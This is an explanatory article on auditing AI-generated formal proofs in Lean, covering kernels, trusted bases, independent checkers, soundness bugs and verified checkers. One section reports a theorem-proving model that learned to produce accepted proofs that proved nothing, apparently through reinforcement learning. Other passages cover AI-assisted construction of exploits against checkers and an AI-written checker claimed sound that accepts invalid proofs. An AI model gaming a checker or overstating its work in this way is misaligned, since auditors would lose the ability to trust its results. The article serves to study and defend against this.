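# Auditing AI-generated formal proofs and proof languages that humans cannot read

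## Formal proofs that people cannot read, and what an audit has to settle

A formal proof is a mathematical argument in an artificial language whose rules are exact enough for a computer program to check every step. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and rely on a trained reader to fill the gaps. A formal proof leaves no gaps, so it is much longer than a prose proof and usually harder to read. For decades people wrote formal proofs slowly by hand, and somebody understood each one before a machine checked it. AI systems now write them too, producing millions of lines. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on one such proof, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026, whose author said that in print it would be far too long for any human to check.

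Auditing such a proof means working out what it establishes and how far anyone can rely on it, while reading only a small part of it. Knowing that a proof is valid is different from knowing what it proves or why it works, but people who hear that a computer has "verified" a theorem tend to assume that all three are settled.

### Inside a proof assistant

Programs called proof assistants check formal proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Leonardo de Moura released Lean as open-source code in 2013, and in 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, to develop it.

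An author working in Lean writes definitions, which name objects such as "prime number", then statements about those objects, then proofs. These all rest on axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. Another lets an author choose an element from any non-empty type, and the third makes related things equal after a construction that groups them together. Few authors start from the axioms, since Mathlib, the library that Lean's community maintains, already holds definitions and theorems from much of mathematics. Relying on Mathlib makes a proof harder to audit, because the meaning of a short statement may depend on a definition that someone else wrote years ago in another file.

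Lean also translates what the author types before checking it. According to the Lean reference manual, a parser turns the characters into a tree, macros replace abbreviations with more basic syntax, and elaboration translates the result into a small core language, filling in whatever the author left implicit. The core language has no pattern matching or recursive definitions, so the elaborator rebuilds those from a few primitive operations. For a proof, the result is a proof term, the fully explicit expression that records the argument. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the term, using a procedure that the next section explains. Rocq's *Core language* describes the same division between convenient input, a proof term, and a kernel that checks that the term has the right type.

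### One small theorem in two forms

The Lean tutorial contains a theorem small enough to follow all the way down. It asserts that if *r* is true and *s* is true, then "*r* and *s* and *r*" is true. With different letters from the tutorial's, the source looks like this:

```
theorem test (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `test` is a name. `r s : Prop` introduces two arbitrary propositions, and `hr : r` introduces a hypothesis named `hr`, which is a proof of *r*. The conclusion comes after the last colon. The symbol ∧ means "and", and Lean groups it to the right, so the conclusion is *r* ∧ (*s* ∧ *r*).

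`by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands for building a proof term. `And.intro` is the rule that turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The first tactic applies this rule with `hr` as the proof of A, which leaves *s* ∧ *r* to prove. The second tactic proves *s* ∧ *r* from `hs` and `hr`.

The leftover goal *s* ∧ *r* appears nowhere in the source, so a reader has to work it out or open the file in an editor that displays the goals. The Lean tutorial notes that tactic proofs can be harder to read because the reader has to predict or guess what each instruction does. This is easy with two tactics, but with two hundred it is most of the work of reading the proof.

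On request, Lean prints the proof term behind the source:

```
theorem test : ∀ (r s : Prop), r → s → r ∧ s ∧ r :=
fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, ⟨hs, hr⟩⟩
```

The hypotheses are now part of the statement, which reads "for all propositions *r* and *s*, *r* implies that *s* implies *r* ∧ *s* ∧ *r*". The proof is now a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair. The angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro`, which builds the pair. In Lean's core language, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a piece of code returns a number when its signature declares one. Here the inner pair has type *s* ∧ *r*, because `hs` proves *s* and `hr` proves *r*. Putting `hr` in front gives the whole pair type *r* ∧ (*s* ∧ *r*), as the statement requires.

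The tutorial also proves `test` with a longer script of five tactics, and Lean produces the same term from it. So the term does not record which script the author wrote, let alone how the author thought of it.

Even the printed term is a version tidied up for people. With the implicit arguments restored, the part after the arrow becomes

```
@And.intro r (s ∧ r) hr (@And.intro s r hs hr)
```

and the kernel does without the variable names too. As *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains, it refers to variables by number, counting outwards from the innermost. That makes `hs` number 0, `hr` 1, *s* 2 and *r* 3, and in an informal notation the same proof comes out as

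```
And.intro #3 (And #2 #3) #1 (And.intro #2 #3 #0 #1)
```

In a thread from the Lean community's chat archive (2025), one user compared the expanded form of a proof to machine code, which people cannot read but a processor executes unambiguously.

### What has to be correct

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an audit's conclusion to hold. The layered design is meant to keep it small. Tactics fall outside it, however complicated they are and whoever or whatever wrote them, because a faulty tactic can at worst produce a faulty term, which the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes Adam Chlipala's name for this property, the de Bruijn criterion. It means that one can ignore bugs in the search for a proof and rely only on the checker that examines the result. This property makes it possible to audit AI-written proofs, because the auditor doesn't need to judge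 how reliable the language model is.

The trusted base includes more than a small kernel. The guide reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, who wrote a standard account of Lean's type theory. The list includes the hardware, firmware and operating system of the machine that runs the check, and the soundness of the logic itself. If a proof stays inside Lean, the base also includes the parser and the elaborator. An auditor can remove these two by exporting the proof as plain data and giving it to a separately written checker.

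The elaborator still has to be trusted, though, because it translates the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel compares one translation with the other. If the elaborated statement differs from what a reader took the source to mean, the kernel cannot detect the difference. *Type Checking in Lean 4* acknowledges that a minimal checker also offers no protection against declarations that are logically sound but meant to deceive, such as a changed definition hidden where no referee will look.

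### Four causes of unreadability

People call a formal proof unreadable for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The most obvious reason people cannot read some formal proofs is their length. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. At one second a line, which is too short to understand it, a reader working eight hours a day would take about 450 days to finish. The Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, shows how much longer mathematics can become when it is formalized. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the start-up Axiom Math had AI agents translate the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million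 lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page. Better writing might shorten such a file considerably and still leave it too long for any one person to read.

Unfamiliar syntax is a much milder problem, and practice solves it. A newcomer who meets `{α : Type}` or `rw [← h]` is stuck only because they don't know the notation, and mathematicians have learned worse notations. *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, an introduction for programmers from the software company LambdaClass, claims that about a dozen tactics cover the vast majority of proofs a reader will meet. That is probably optimistic for research mathematics.

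Even an expert who reads Lean fluently may be unable to follow a proof that lacks structure. Lean lets an author label the branches of an argument, name intermediate facts and write comments, but the kernel requires none of this. Where the author supplies no names, Lean generates them, so the displayed goals fill with hypotheses called `a✝¹` and `a✝²`. Unused theorems also stay in the file. Claude's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, and the finished proof uses 29,500 of them. A reader who picked one of the other 800 would have no warning that the proof doesn't use it. A person or program can fix this kind of unreadability afterwards by reorganising and annotating the file, without affecting the proof's validity.

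Some formats were never meant for people to read, such as Lean's export format and the certificates that automated solvers emit. The numbered version of `test` above is similar, and it is already unpleasant to read even though it is a single line whose mathematics a beginner could follow. The checker should print the declarations back in ordinary Lean notation for a person to read. *Type Checking in Lean 4* does not suggest that anyone inspect an export file. Learning the format would be wasted effort when a program can translate it.

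A large AI-written proof can have all four problems at once, but an auditor rarely needs to fix them all. Different questions about a proof require reading different parts of it, and one important question can be answered without reading any of it.

### Five questions for an audit

The Lean reference manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. An audit of an AI-generated proof needs to divide these questions further.

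1. Does every step follow? The question is whether the proof term really derives its conclusion from the permitted axioms. A kernel settles this for a proof of any length, given enough computing time. The auditor also has to look at the list of axioms, since Lean allows an author to add new ones (false ones included) or to write `sorry` where a proof should be, and both show up in that list.

2. Is the theorem proved exactly the theorem stated? An artefact with thousands of theorems in it may prove something slightly different from the one its author announced. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's flexible syntax lets someone override the definition of the natural numbers and then prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and is nothing of the kind. Both sides of this comparison are formal, so a program can make it, provided that somebody has written the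 intended statement down in a file that the proof's author did not control.

3. Does that statement mean what people intend? Here one side of the comparison is an idea in ordinary mathematical language, and no kernel has access to it. LambdaClass gives the example of a sorting function. One can prove that its output has the same length as its input, and the theorem will be perfectly correct, but it leaves out the requirement that the output be in order. The name for success here is faithfulness. The amount to read can be small, even when the proof is enormous, but it includes the definitions on which the statement depends.

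4. Does the accompanying prose describe this proof? Formal proofs often arrive with a paper or comments, and an AI system may have written those too. Suppose the file for `test` carried a comment announcing a proof by contradiction. Lean would accept it as before, since the kernel never receives the comments, and a reader would come away with a false belief about the argument.

5. Why is the result true? A mathematician who asks this wants the idea, something to reuse on another problem. For `test` the term itself is the explanation. For Fermat's Last Theorem it plainly is not: Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the community project to formalise the same theorem, compiled Anthropic's code himself and, as The Next Web reports, said that the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

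Buzzard published his own checklist on 12 November 2026, which is summarised in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. He asked whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits some flaw in Lean. Compilation and flaws in Lean both concern whether every step follows. The other two items match the questions about the stated theorem and its intended meaning. He leaves out the prose and the explanation, which is reasonable for a list about whether to believe a result. They matter when people want to learn from the result or have read only the paper.

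A satisfactory answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a satisfactory answer to the others. A valid derivation may prove a useless statement, a faithful statement may have a gap in its proof, and a correct formal proof may come with a paper that describes a different argument. When a human author has spent months on a formal proof, an auditor can often assume that the author knew what it was supposed to say, and so check one answer and infer the rest. An auditor cannot assume this about AI output. The Lean manual's advice on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the same precautions for both.

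### Is a proof nobody can survey still a proof?

Philosophers argued over a version of this problem long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer for much of the case-checking, and acknowledged that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally considered acceptable.

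Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has changed the concept of proof to admit something like experiment. He held that a proof is convincing, open to formalisation, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole of it and confirm it. Nobody could do that with the computer's share of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed that share because they believed the machine had run properly, which is the kind of evidence a laboratory provides. The distinction between proofs and experiments goes back to Wittgenstein, and it became one of the themes of the debate that Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct. The theorem was still causing controversy when Calude (2001) surveyed its history in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*.

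Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, if mathematicians adopt a new way of checking, their methods change but the concept of proof does not.

Teller's position seems the stronger one on validity, and later events support it. Human survey turned out to be an unreliable standard. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, and could declare themselves only 99 per cent certain. Hales then turned to formal proof and completed one in 2014. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had already checked a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq in the 2000s. Appel and Haken's program served only one theorem, whereas a kernel serves every theorem in its system and is short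 enough for people to survey. People can therefore at least carry out the survey Tymoczko wanted on the kernel, if not on the proof itself.

His complaint still applies when the question is why a result is true. A mathematician who surveys a kernel instead of a proof learns about the kernel, but misses the understanding that surveying a proof usually gives. The Lean and Mathlib communities faced the same gap in November 2026. In their joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis, reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they declare full confidence in the proof and look forward to the work that will help explain its new ideas.

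## Checking every step by machine

A kernel receives a name, a statement and a proof term. It computes the term's type and admits the theorem if that type matches the statement. If the kernel works correctly, this check determines whether every step follows. But a kernel is a program and may have bugs, so auditors also use second checkers, and recently some that have themselves been proved correct.

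### Inferring a type and comparing it

The small theorem `test` from the previous section, which derives *r* ∧ *s* ∧ *r* from *r* and *s*, has this proof term:

```
fun r s hr hs => @And.intro r (s ∧ r) hr (@And.intro s r hs hr)
```

The kernel first records the types of the four variables after `fun`: the propositions *r* and *s*, and their proofs `hr` and `hs`. The rest of the term applies the function `And.intro` to four arguments, and the kernel has a single rule for applications. It looks up what type of argument the function expects, infers the type of the argument it actually got, and checks that the two agree. The type of `And.intro` is

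```
And.intro : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → a ∧ b
```

Substituting *r* for `a` and *s* ∧ *r* for `b` gives `r → (s ∧ r) → r ∧ (s ∧ r)`. The next argument, `hr`, has type *r*, as required. The last argument must have type *s* ∧ *r*, and the kernel confirms that it does by applying the same rule to the inner `And.intro`. The whole body then has type *r* ∧ (*s* ∧ *r*). Restoring the four variables in front gives the statement of `test`, so the kernel accepts the proof.

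If the author had swapped `hs` and `hr` in the inner pair, the term would have a proof of *r* where a proof of *s* is required. The kernel would reject it, because *r* and *s* are arbitrary propositions and nothing makes them equal.

In `test` the types match symbol for symbol. More often they match only after some calculation. Lean's proof `rfl` establishes *a* = *a* for any *a*, and Lean also accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. To do so, the kernel has to find out that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. If S(*n*) stands for the number after *n*, Lean defines addition by two equations, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). The calculation then goes

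```
2 + S(S(0))  →  S(2 + S(0))  →  S(S(2 + 0))  →  S(S(2))
```

and the last expression is 4. Two expressions are equal by definition when steps like these bring them to the same form. The kernel may replace a name by its definition, apply a function to its argument, or run a recursive definition one step further. It also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

Equality by definition is narrower than mathematical equality. The first equation gives *n* + 0 = *n* at once, but unfolding never gives 0 + *n* = *n*, because the recursion works through the second number, which is unknown here. An author has to prove it by induction. In a 2022 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, Jason Rute recalled that no algorithm can decide equality by definition in Lean in every case. Practical kernels therefore use a procedure that sometimes misses an equality or runs for too long.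 Such a failure makes the kernel reject a valid proof, which is a nuisance, but accepting a proof of something false is dangerous. A checker is sound if it never does this, and a defect that lets it do so is a soundness bug.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Someone looking for a proof must choose each step from many plausible ones. With ten candidates at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps. Good mathematicians and good AI systems avoid nearly all of that search, but they still try many approaches that fail. The finished proof term records the choice that worked at each step, so the checker can check those twenty steps without searching.

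Checking even a large library takes a modest amount of processor time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark that runs Lean checkers on a common set of test files, includes a 5.9-gigabyte export of the Mathlib library. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check it. The fastest checker listed, a Rust program called nano-lean, took 63 seconds.

The size of a proof is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because a short term can require a long calculation. The official kernel takes 14 seconds to check one 111-kilobyte test file in the Arena, but only 0.38 seconds to check another that is more than thirty times as large.

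Authors sometimes run a slow calculation as compiled code instead of in the kernel, and the kernel then accepts the result without checking it. Lean's reference manual warns that external checkers cannot check such proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Since version 4.29.0, Lean's tactics for this have added a separate axiom for each calculation. Printing the axioms behind a theorem shows these, and an auditor who finds one has to add the compiler to the trusted base.

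### Exporting a proof and replaying it elsewhere

When Lean elaborates a proof file, it runs the file's tactics, which are programs and can do whatever any other program on the computer can do. In the discussion that Rute (2025) started with *A better Lean checker*, Niels Voss pointed out that, in an extreme case, a file could contain a virus that changes Lean itself so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. A report that the kernel accepted a proof is therefore weak evidence if it comes from a process that has already run the untrusted file's code.

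Lean's manual describes checks of increasing strength. In everyday use, the editor shows a pair of blue marks when the kernel has accepted a theorem. Printing the axioms catches gaps in the earlier results that the theorem uses. The next check is a tool called lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on every declaration in Lean's compiled files and catches theorems inserted without a check. However, it relies on those files being well formed, and an attacker could craft files that are not.

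For proofs from an untrusted author, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. It builds the project in a sandbox, an environment that the project's code cannot leave, and exports the proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, the official kernel and, if the auditor wants, an external checker then replay the proof from that data. They read expressions from the data and never run any code from it. Comparator also matches the theorem against a trusted challenge file, which concerns what the theorem says more than whether the proof is valid.

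An export also lets other people write checkers, in any language and without reusing Lean's code. The best-known external checker is Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust. Xataka reports that in November 2026 it accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 28 minutes on 80 threads. Mario Carneiro wrote another checker, lean4lean, in Lean itself. He concedes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that there are reasons to avoid Lean when the aim is a truly independent verifier. But Lean has one advantage over Rust here, because people can write a program in Lean and prove theorems about it in the same language.

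Exporting protects against bugs like the one Patrick Hulin found in the summer of 2026 with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Code running there already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect checks with comparator. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 describes the fix.

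### The soundness bug of July 2026

The next bug came to light within days, and it did affect comparator. It involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

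*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces long extracts from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut Kumar's file down to a short proof of `False`, which should be unprovable, and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, who also works on Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected release, 4.32.2, came out the same day.

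The kernel was missing a type check for nested inductive types, which are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. De Moura calls this an implementation mistake and says that Lean's underlying theory does not have this flaw. An ordinary author could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's front end performs that check before it passes a declaration to the kernel.

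Nanoda did make that check. It accepted the file because of an unrelated omission of its own, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The file therefore depended on a different defect in each program, and both were present for a short time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available, which seems likely given Hulin's discovery in the same month.

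According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, the bug worked even when proofs were checked with comparator, and anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs should update nanoda as well. Beyond the fix for the missing check, the Lean Focused Research Organization promised more testing and more independent checkers. Lean's notes on a later release list further soundness fixes, including some for bugs that still work after a proof is exported and get past comparator unless the auditor also runs an external checker.

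Machine Logic's blog post on the Collatz episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

### When a second checker helps

The usual argument for a second checker is a multiplication. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a given bad proof with probability 1 in 1,000. The probability that both accept it is

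```
P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
```

Suppose two checkers are each wrong one time in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together one time in a million. But if, when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong one time in ten, then both are wrong together one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. If the second checker copies the first one's code, it will be wrong almost every time the first is, so running it adds almost nothing.

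The kernel bug in July also affected lean4lean, because Carneiro had ported lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the reference implementation. Two checkers written in different programming languages are not independent if one follows the other's source code.

The Arena shows how easily checkers can come to share code. According to the Lean community's chat archive, it had five checkers in February 2026. By late November it had 36, including programs in COBOL, Solidity and TeX, but not all were written independently. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork, or modified copy, of nanoda.

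Even separate code doesn't guarantee separate errors, because programmers tend to go wrong in the same difficult places. The Arena's test set includes 97 invalid proofs. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept none of them and nine accept at least one. Four of the nine, called nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-fast, accept 2, 2, 3 and 5 invalid proofs respectively. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the tests, the chance that some proof would fool all four would be at most

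```
97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97) ≈ 0.00007
```

or about 1 in 15,000. Yet one proof does fool all four. The table can't reveal whether they share code or only a misunderstanding, but the test names give a hint. All five of metalean-fast's errors involve tests with "nested" in the name, the same part of Lean in which the official kernel had its July bug.

Multiplying probabilities in this way also assumes that bad proofs turn up at random. An author who wants to deceive an auditor can look for a defect in each checker and build one file that triggers them all, as the Collatz file did. This can succeed only if every checker has an exploitable defect on the day of the audit. If each of two checkers independently has a 1 in 20 chance of having one, both will have one on about 1 day in 400. That risk is much lower than with a single checker, but much higher than one in a million. De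 Moura similarly concluded that a second kernel still helps, provided that the auditor runs current versions of both.

### Do AI systems exploit these bugs unprompted?

An AI system told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to find a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, though he had seen publicity stunts in which a person made an agent look sneaky. He was writing in December 2026, after that summer's spike in bug reports, so he knew how good the models had become at finding bugs.

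The closest thing to a counterexample is from 2025, when a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced "proofs" that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Rute found this alarming because people had believed that a theorem could avoid the kernel's check only if somebody wrote special code for that purpose, and DeepSeek's model had done it with everyday tactics. Nobody had asked the model to cheat. Participants in the discussion suspected that it had learned the trick by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. A model that tries millions of proofs may stumble on one that the checker wrongly accepts, and the reward then makes it more likely to do the same again. Rute added that this does not require the model to plan any deception.

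Whether the case contradicts Breitner depends on how one reads him. The model benefited from a bug in Lean without being instructed to. But the bug let a theorem bypass the kernel, so the model did not defeat the kernel's own checks, and it had not set out to find a weakness. For an auditor, the model's intentions matter less than the result, which is an invalid proof that looks valid.

Training also creates pressure to use weak checks. Bailey doubted in the same discussion that one tool could serve everybody, because replaying a whole project takes too long inside a training loop. A model is therefore most likely to learn bad habits during training, and somebody has to catch them in the final audit. The newer and much faster checkers in the Arena may reduce this pressure.

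So Breitner's observation is reassuring about how agents have behaved so far, but it is little evidence of what they are capable of. Kumar's disproof and Hulin's bug both show that current models can help find soundness bugs when a person wants them to.

### What a verified checker proves

Testing and extra checkers make soundness bugs rarer. A verified checker is a more ambitious remedy. Its author writes the checker and also proves a theorem about it, roughly of this form:

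> If the checker accepts an export that contains a theorem with statement φ and uses only the permitted axioms, then φ is true when read as a claim about sets.

This is a soundness theorem relative to set theory. It uses set theory because "true" needs a definition that does not depend on the checker, and set theory is well studied and mathematicians can interpret nearly everything else in it.

The interpretation turns each type into a set and each term into an element of a set. Breitner writes `[e]` for the meaning of an expression `e`. The type `A → B` becomes the set of functions from `[A]` to `[B]`. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with exactly one element. A proof of a proposition is an element of its set, so a false proposition has no proofs.

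For example, the theorem `test` has the type `r → s → r ∧ s ∧ r` for given *r* and *s*. If both propositions are true, the conclusion has an element and a function can return it. If either is false, one of the arrows has the empty set as its domain. There is exactly one function out of the empty set, so the type again has an element. The statement is therefore true in all four cases. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no elements, so a checker that satisfies the soundness theorem can never accept a proof of `False`.

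Proving such a theorem means showing that each of the checker's operations respects the interpretation. If the checker infers that `e` has type `t`, then `[e]` must be an element of `[t]`, and if it decides that `e` and `e'` are equal by definition, then `[e]` and `[e']` must be the same set. Under this interpretation, a true proposition's set has only one element, so any two proofs of the proposition have the same meaning and Lean may treat them as equal.

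Types of types are harder to interpret. Lean has an infinite tower of them, called universes, and the set for each universe has to be large enough that ordinary constructions on its members never lead outside it. Set theorists call such sizes strongly inaccessible cardinals, and the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not prove that any exist. According to Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro established that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding the axiom that infinitely many such cardinals exist. Bresolin and Mamino add that Lean proves a formula of second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, exactly when this extended set theory does. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so anyone who believes the extended set theory has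 no separate reason to distrust Lean's logic in a proof of the theorem.

Some type theorists want more than a set-theoretic proof. In the 2022 discussion, Rute suspected that such a proof would not satisfy the developers of Coq. They care about properties of the calculation itself, such as subject reduction, which means that calculating with an expression never changes its type. Such properties matter for designing a programming language, but an auditor needs to know whether accepted theorems are true, and an interpretation in sets settles that.

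### From a verifying checker to con-leche

By the summer of 2026, Lean had no finished verified checker. Carneiro had been working towards one for years, but the mathematical theory behind lean4lean was incomplete. Breitner, who was on leave, wondered whether there was a quicker way to build one.

His first idea was a *verifying* checker, which would produce a proof in set theory for each step of each run. Anyone could then rely on that particular result, even though the checker itself would not be verified, meaning proved correct in general. On 30 July, two days after the report of the kernel bug, he asked Claude to add a small set-theory prover to a copy of nanoda. The prover had to prove `[e] = [e']` each time the checker simplified `e` to `e'`, and `[e] ∈ [t]` each time the checker inferred that `e` had type `t`.

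After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough. It was slow partly because it had to build and carry around large set-theoretic statements, and partly because of a subtler problem.

To simplify `(fun x => b) a`, the checker substitutes `a` for `x` in `b`. In type theory, if the whole expression has a type, then `a` must have the type that the function expects. With sets, knowing that the expression's value belongs to some set doesn't show that `a` is in the function's domain. The checker therefore had to infer the types of the parts again before each such step, just to write the proof. Breitner called this extra work a "certification tax" and eventually gave up the design.

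Breitner kept one by-product of this work, the code he had written to justify nested inductive types. It builds them from simpler types and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the result behaves as it should. He extended the code to every kind of inductive type, starting from only five basic ones, and announced it on 17 August as a separate tool, lean-inductive-models. The tool reduces a complicated part of Lean's logic to something much easier to reason about. Breitner had always thought the theory of nested types plausible, but he expected errors in the implementation because its bookkeeping is awkward, and the July bug was an error of this kind.

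He then wrote con-leche, a verified checker. Its soundness proof covers every run of the program, so a run doesn't have to justify its individual steps. The checker was new when the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November, and people used it, along with other checkers, to check that proof.

The Arena's results from late November show the new checker's drawbacks. A checker may decline a test, for example because it does not support a feature, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined.

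| Checker | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | rejects all | accepts all | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | rejects all | accepts 148, declines 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | rejects all | accepts 143, rejects 7 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | rejects 94, declines 3 | accepts 144, declines 6 | 17.0 min |
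| con-ron | Rust | rejects 94, declines 3 | accepts 144, declines 6 | 9.6 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | accepts 2, rejects 84, declines 11 | accepts 116, rejects 1, declines 33 | over the time limit |

The verified program con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the official kernel's time. It declines nine tests but gives no wrong answers on the others.

Less has been published about con-ron. Its name and its scores, which are identical to con-leche's, suggest that it is a Rust version of the same design, and it is nearly twice as fast. A soundness theorem about a Lean program does not automatically apply to even a faithful Rust translation, so without a proof for the Rust code or for the translation, con-ron is a good but unverified checker.

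The lean4lean program works and can check all of Mathlib. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* confirms that all seven of lean4lean's errors are rejections of valid proofs. In December, Breitner passed on rumours that the program's proof of correctness was finished, but that AI had done the work and it was still unpublished. Until that proof is published, lean4lean is a useful second checker whose proof of correctness counts as unfinished. The July bug showed that such a checker can inherit a flaw from the original checker.

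Describing a program as sound does not prove that it is. The AI agent Claude Code wrote all of the proof checker vow-lean-kernel, in a language designed for such agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as sound by construction on what it accepts, but the results directly below that description show it accepting two invalid proofs.

### The assumptions that remain

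A soundness theorem is about a program as a mathematical object. The program that runs is machine code produced by a compiler, and it relies on a library of basic functions. If the compiler or one of those functions is wrong, the running program may accept something that the program in the theorem would reject.

Such mistakes do occur outside the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its blue marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the mistake to one of Lean's low-level functions for handling text, and stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The defect affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A verified checker that runs as compiled Lean code also depends on low-level functions, and its soundness theorem does not cover the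 behavior of their compiled versions.

Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, goes furthest in closing this gap. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has itself been proved correct, so their soundness theorem covers the machine code. The trusted base therefore no longer includes the compiler, but it still includes the processor and the formal description of how the processor behaves. Nobody has yet published anything comparable for Lean, whose logic is more complex and much larger than HOL Light's.

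MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is closer to what Carneiro has in mind for Lean. It describes Rocq's type theory inside Rocq and includes a type checker proved to follow the rules of that theory. It assumes normalisation, which means that every calculation with a well-typed expression ends, instead of interpreting the rules in set theory. An auditor who relies on MetaRocq's theorem therefore has to believe that Rocq's calculations terminate, whereas relying on Candle's theorem requires belief in a model of set theory.

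Both projects would still need an assumption however much more work went into them. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that Lean, with no extra assumptions, proved that a checker for the whole of Lean never accepts a proof of `False`. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, there would be a proof of `False`, and a checker that accepts every valid Lean proof would accept it. This soundness theorem would therefore prove, inside Lean, that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can prove this only if it is inconsistent, and then the proof would be worthless.

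One way around the obstacle is to assume something that Lean cannot prove, such as the existence of enough large sets to interpret the whole of Lean. The other is to have the checker support only part of Lean, for example a fixed number of universes, and use Lean's full strength to prove that part sound. In the extreme case, a checker that rejects every proof is sound without any assumptions, but it is useless. The more of Lean a checker accepts, the stronger the assumption its soundness proof needs.

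A checker cannot establish its own correctness, because a broken checker might accept a broken proof of it. One of the Arena's test files bears con-leche's name and is presumably an export of con-leche's own Lean code and proofs. Con-leche accepts the file, but it is better evidence that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean do too, since the proof then doesn't rest on a single program. Running the checkers on different computers also guards against the rare hardware fault that corrupts one run. If they all agree, the main remaining assumption is that the set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians already believe.

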